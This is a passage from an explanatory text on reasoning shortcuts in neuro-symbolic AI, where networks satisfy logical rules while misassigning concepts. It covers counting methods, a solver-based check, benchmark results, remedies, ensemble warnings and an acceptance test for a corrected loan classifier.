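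The same could happen to the loan classifier. If the bank's only rule about late payments and large debts is that either one makes an applicant high-risk, the network can confuse the two without making a wrong decision. If the bank later exempted some late payers, the network would then apply the exemption to people with large debts.

### Counting the meanings that fit

The swap is only one of many shortcuts for the driving rule. Let g be what is really in a picture, α(g) what the network reports, and β the rule that turns a report into a decision. Marconato and colleagues count the assignments α for which

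β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The network must report a clear road correctly, because any other report would make the car stop. But it can report each of the three stop scenes as any of the three, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments fit the rule, and 26 of them are wrong. The table lists the reports that remain possible as we add information:

| Information | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Both | Assignments |
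|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | Red, pedestrian or both | Red, pedestrian or both | Red, pedestrian or both | 27 |
| Emergency rule as well | Red | Pedestrian or both | Pedestrian or both | 4 |
| Labels for the light when there is only a pedestrian | Red | Pedestrian | Pedestrian or both | 2 |
| Labels for the light when there are both | Red | Pedestrian | Both | 1 |

The emergency rule helps because a scene with only a red light now requires "stop" ordinarily and "go" in an emergency, and only one report gives both answers. All four remaining assignments recognise pedestrians correctly, but they can still be wrong about the light when a pedestrian is present. This would matter if the car also had to record who ran a red light.

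More pictures of the same four scenes would not rule out any of the 27 assignments. Missing scenes make the problem worse. If no training picture shows a pedestrian at a red light, the network can label that scene in any of four ways, and the number of assignments that fit rises to 36.

The network's design can also remove shortcuts. If one part of the network sees only the traffic light and another sees only the road, only the correct assignment satisfies the driving rule. With a clear road, both parts must report nothing, so only the light can make the car stop when there is no pedestrian. But someone has to separate the light from the road in every picture. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues note in their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025, revised August 2026) that automatic tools for this introduce their own errors.

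Separate processing doesn't help with every rule. Suppose a network must determine whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, differ. Even if it processes each digit separately, it can classify every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still always give the correct answer. If it had to output their sum instead, two zeros would give 2, and training would correct the mistake.

### Checking the rules before training

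Larger problems have too many assignments to list by hand. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a constraint solver to look for shortcuts before training. A developer specifies the network's outputs, the concept each should represent, and the rules. The solver excludes the intended assignment and searches for another that satisfies every rule. If there is none, the rules fix the meaning of the concepts. Otherwise, the solver returns the shortcuts it found.

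In one of their examples, four outputs n₀ to n₃ should represent the digits 0 to 3. The rules are n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. If each digit must appear once, eight assignments fit:

(0, 1, 2, 3), (0, 2, 1, 3), (3, 1, 2, 0), (3, 2, 1, 0),
(1, 0, 3, 2), (1, 3, 0, 2), (2, 0, 3, 1), (2, 3, 0, 1)

A label showing that n₀ is 0 leaves the first two assignments, and a label showing that n₁ is 1 leaves only the intended one. In general, with k shortcuts and r concepts, finding the right assignment takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels. Here log₄ 8 = 1.5, so the minimum is two. Finding the right assignment never takes more labels than there are outputs on which the fitting assignments disagree.

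Looking only for swaps of two digits would miss some shortcuts. Suppose three outputs should represent 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Then (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy the rules, but swapping two digits in any of them breaks a rule.

Takemura and colleagues prove that checking for shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every set of rules. Their solver still took about half a second or less on each of eight tasks from rsbench, a collection that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. The solver stopped counting at 10,000. The last column shows how many outputs a simple repair procedure, working one at a time, had to tie to their intended concepts to remove all shortcuts when concepts could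 repeat.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if concepts can repeat | Shortcuts if each concept appears once | Outputs fixed by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digits: Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Digits: EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Digits: Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapes: Kandinsky | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| Shapes: CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Failed |
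| Driving: BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| Driving: SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed |

On the digit tasks, one or two labelled concepts were enough. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the procedure had to fix every output, which amounts to labelling every concept. However, the solver used only two to eight invented cases for each of these tasks, so the full training data might rule out many of these shortcuts. It is also puzzling that the two failed runs had not finished after 100 steps, since each step should fix a new output and the procedure should therefore finish after at most 8 or 21.

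The check is most useful when it finds no shortcuts, because adding rules or data can't create any. When it does find shortcuts, it doesn't show whether a network will learn one, or which one it would learn.

### How often trained networks take shortcuts

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained networks to tell whether three bits contain an odd number of ones and to add two handwritten digits. The training data for both tasks included every combination of concepts. For each method, they collected 30 networks that fitted the labels almost perfectly. On the bits, every network had learned a shortcut. On the sums, 97 percent of the networks had learned one with DeepProbLog, 83 percent with the semantic loss and 100 percent with LTN. When the networks processed each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

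Bortolotti and colleagues tested harder tasks. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100 for the final answers and for the concepts. The concept bottleneck model learned from a small number of concept labels, while the other two methods had none.

| Task | DeepProbLog: answers | DeepProbLog: concepts | LTN: answers | LTN: concepts | Bottleneck: answers | Bottleneck: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
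| Adding digits (EvenOdd) | 94 | 6 | 66 | 5 | 89 | 44 |
| Patterns of shapes (Kandinsky) | 87 | 25 | 77 | 35 | 36 | 59 |
| Simulated driving (SDD-OIA) | 80 | 49 | 82 | 46 | 60 | 61 |

When Bortolotti and colleagues changed the driving rules to those for an ambulance, the answer scores fell to 62 for DeepProbLog, 72 for LTN and 45 for the bottleneck model. These figures show that a high answer score is poor evidence that a model has learned the right concepts. They don't measure how common shortcuts are in general, because the researchers chose tasks that allow shortcuts.

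The problem also occurs with real photographs. On BDD-OIA, which has dashcam pictures and 21 concepts, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for answers but only 39.4 for concepts. Training it with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5. A network trained only on the concept labels scored 60.3, so most of the remaining errors are probably ordinary recognition mistakes or errors in the labels.

### What reduces shortcuts

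The 2023 experiments also compared several remedies on the EvenOdd task. Its training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can therefore mistake even digits for odd ones, and odd for even, and still get every sum right, even if it reads each digit separately. The table gives concept scores out of 100.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
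|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction requires the network to redraw the picture from its concepts and from details of style such as handwriting. This discourages the network from classifying a 3 and a 5 as the same digit, but a network that swaps their names can still redraw both. The entropy term rewards the network for using all the concepts about equally often. It also prevents digits from merging, but it doesn't determine which name belongs to which digit. The labels can do that, but here they worked well only when combined with other measures, and not for the semantic loss. Marconato and colleagues attribute the poor result with the semantic loss to the extra neural layer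 that predicts the answer in their version of it.

Training on two tasks at once was more reliable. With a few pairs of digits, networks that learned only to add scored zero for concepts, and those that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78. Networks that learned both scored at least 98 with all three methods.

The second task has to separate the right concepts. In the overview by Marconato and colleagues, the training data contain only the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). A network that must give the sum and say whether the first digit is larger can still read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product instead of the comparison, and state that only the correct reading then fits. But swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 leaves the sums and products unchanged. Adding the pair (5, 3) would rule this out, since the network would read it as (4,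 2) and get the wrong sum and product.

Some recent methods need fewer labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled example per concept to choose between meanings that fit the final answers equally well. According to the overview, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that such examples can remove as many shortcuts as full concept labels if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's activations. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reports that linking each network output to exactly one logical statement greatly reduces shortcuts on digit tasks. Shortcuts are harder to remove in real driving tasks. The overview lists four remedies that researchers have tested on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and labelled examples, and none removed every shortcut.

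### Networks that disagree

If shortcuts remain, an ensemble can at least show which concepts to distrust. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several networks to give the right answers while assigning concepts differently, then average their concept predictions. Suppose one network labels every pedestrian as a red light, and another labels every red light as a pedestrian. Given a picture of a pedestrian, the first predicts "red light" and the second "pedestrian". The average is 0.5 for each, which warns the user that these concepts are unreliable. If both networks recognise green lights, the average for that concept stays near 0 or 1.

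The average must keep each network's predictions together. If we treated the two values of 0.5 as independent, the probability of neither a red light nor a pedestrian would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the car would have a 25 percent chance of going although both networks predict "stop".

According to the overview, five to ten networks are usually enough, and people can save effort by labelling the concepts on which the networks disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

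### Watching truth values

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge reasoning shortcuts in their 2024 article. They expect a person in the loop to reduce the risk by comparing the network's truth values with human interpretations. But for the swapped driving network, the ordinary rule has a truth value of 1 on every picture, as it would for a correct network.

A different query might expose the swap. If the network also recognises green lights, a user could ask whether a light is ever red and green at once. When a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, the swapped network outputs both colours, and the rule "red, therefore not green" gets a low truth value. This works only if the user thinks of a rule that the shortcut breaks and has pictures that test it, so it cannot reveal a shortcut that satisfies every rule the user has.

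Looking at individual pictures is a better safeguard. A user who sees a RedLight value of 0.98 next to a picture of a pedestrian on an open road will notice the error at once. But comparing the network's value with what the picture shows amounts to labelling the concept.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez trained their probes on labelled images, which tie each probe to a meaning at the start. Retraining the network can change the activations that a probe reads, so the probe may start to respond to something else. The revised GoogLeNet still gave the quagga a high value for "horse-like and striped", but we would need to test the probes again on labelled images to know whether this value still means the same thing.

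### An acceptance test for a corrected network

The bank should run six checks before it uses a corrected classifier. In the examples, the officer has added the exemption for late payers with a stable income.

| Check | What to do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Have people label the concepts in new cases, including rare combinations | The network stops recognising a stable income when there are late payments |
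| Response to interventions | Change one concept in a case whose facts are known | The decision stays the same after its only reason is gone |
| Truth of the rule | Calculate it only for cases that people say meet the condition, and report how many there are | The rule scores 0.97 on all applicants but 0.40 on the exempted ones |
| Shifted data | Repeat the first three checks on applicants from another year or region | Concept accuracy or the rule's truth value falls sharply |
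| Earlier abilities | Compare each kind of case with the network before the correction | Late payers without a stable income start getting loans they can't repay |
| The rule itself | Compare its conclusions with known outcomes, and ask another expert | The network obeys the rule and its decisions get worse |

High average accuracy on a concept can hide failure in a small group. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 applicants have both late payments and a stable income, and the network misses the stable income in all 30. It can still be 97 percent accurate on that concept. People should label a separate sample of such applicants. If they check 60 and find no errors, the bank can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate among them is below 5 percent.

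The check should also use people's labels to select the cases relevant to the rule. Otherwise, a network that no longer recognises a stable income would leave out the cases that break the rule.

If we know what is in a picture, an intervention can reveal that a network has swapped pedestrians and red lights. Suppose the picture shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. If we set the network's Pedestrian value to 0, a correct network changes its decision to "go", but the swapped network still stops because it has wrongly detected a red light. In an ordinary network, an interchange intervention can replace the original activity with the activity produced by another picture that people have labelled.

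Good results on the first three checks may not carry over to new conditions. A new rule for the same concepts is a particularly useful test because it can separate concepts that the old rule treated alike. The ambulance rules separated such concepts in simulated driving.

Successfully correcting a model's concepts can still make its answers worse. On BDD-OIA, concept labels improved DeepProbLog's concepts, but its score for answers fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Whether that drop is acceptable depends on which decisions got worse.

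If the network has only swapped two concepts, the bank may be able to swap their names back instead of retraining it. This doesn't work if the network has merged them. For example, a network that labels every obstacle as a red light no longer distinguishes the two, so renaming can't separate them.

### When the person is wrong

The retraining experiments described so far show little about how often people write good corrections. Researchers wrote most of the rules, and the X-ray study relied on one clinician's edits. A better test would give the same faulty classifier to many loan officers and compare their corrections on applicants none of them had seen.

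Annotators also make mistakes. In many BDD-OIA pictures where a left turn was allowed, they had marked as absent the concepts that would justify the turn. Training on those labels taught the network to miss these concepts, so its mistakes would have passed a check against labels from the same source.

Even specialists can also get a short rule wrong. The ambulance rule printed in the rsbench paper applies both the ordinary and the emergency version when there is no emergency, and neither when there is one. The 2025 overview seems to swap the two versions. These mistakes are probably in the text and not in the experiments, but a network trained on either formula could obey it perfectly and still drive badly. Working through the four scenes by hand, with and without an emergency, would reveal both mistakes.
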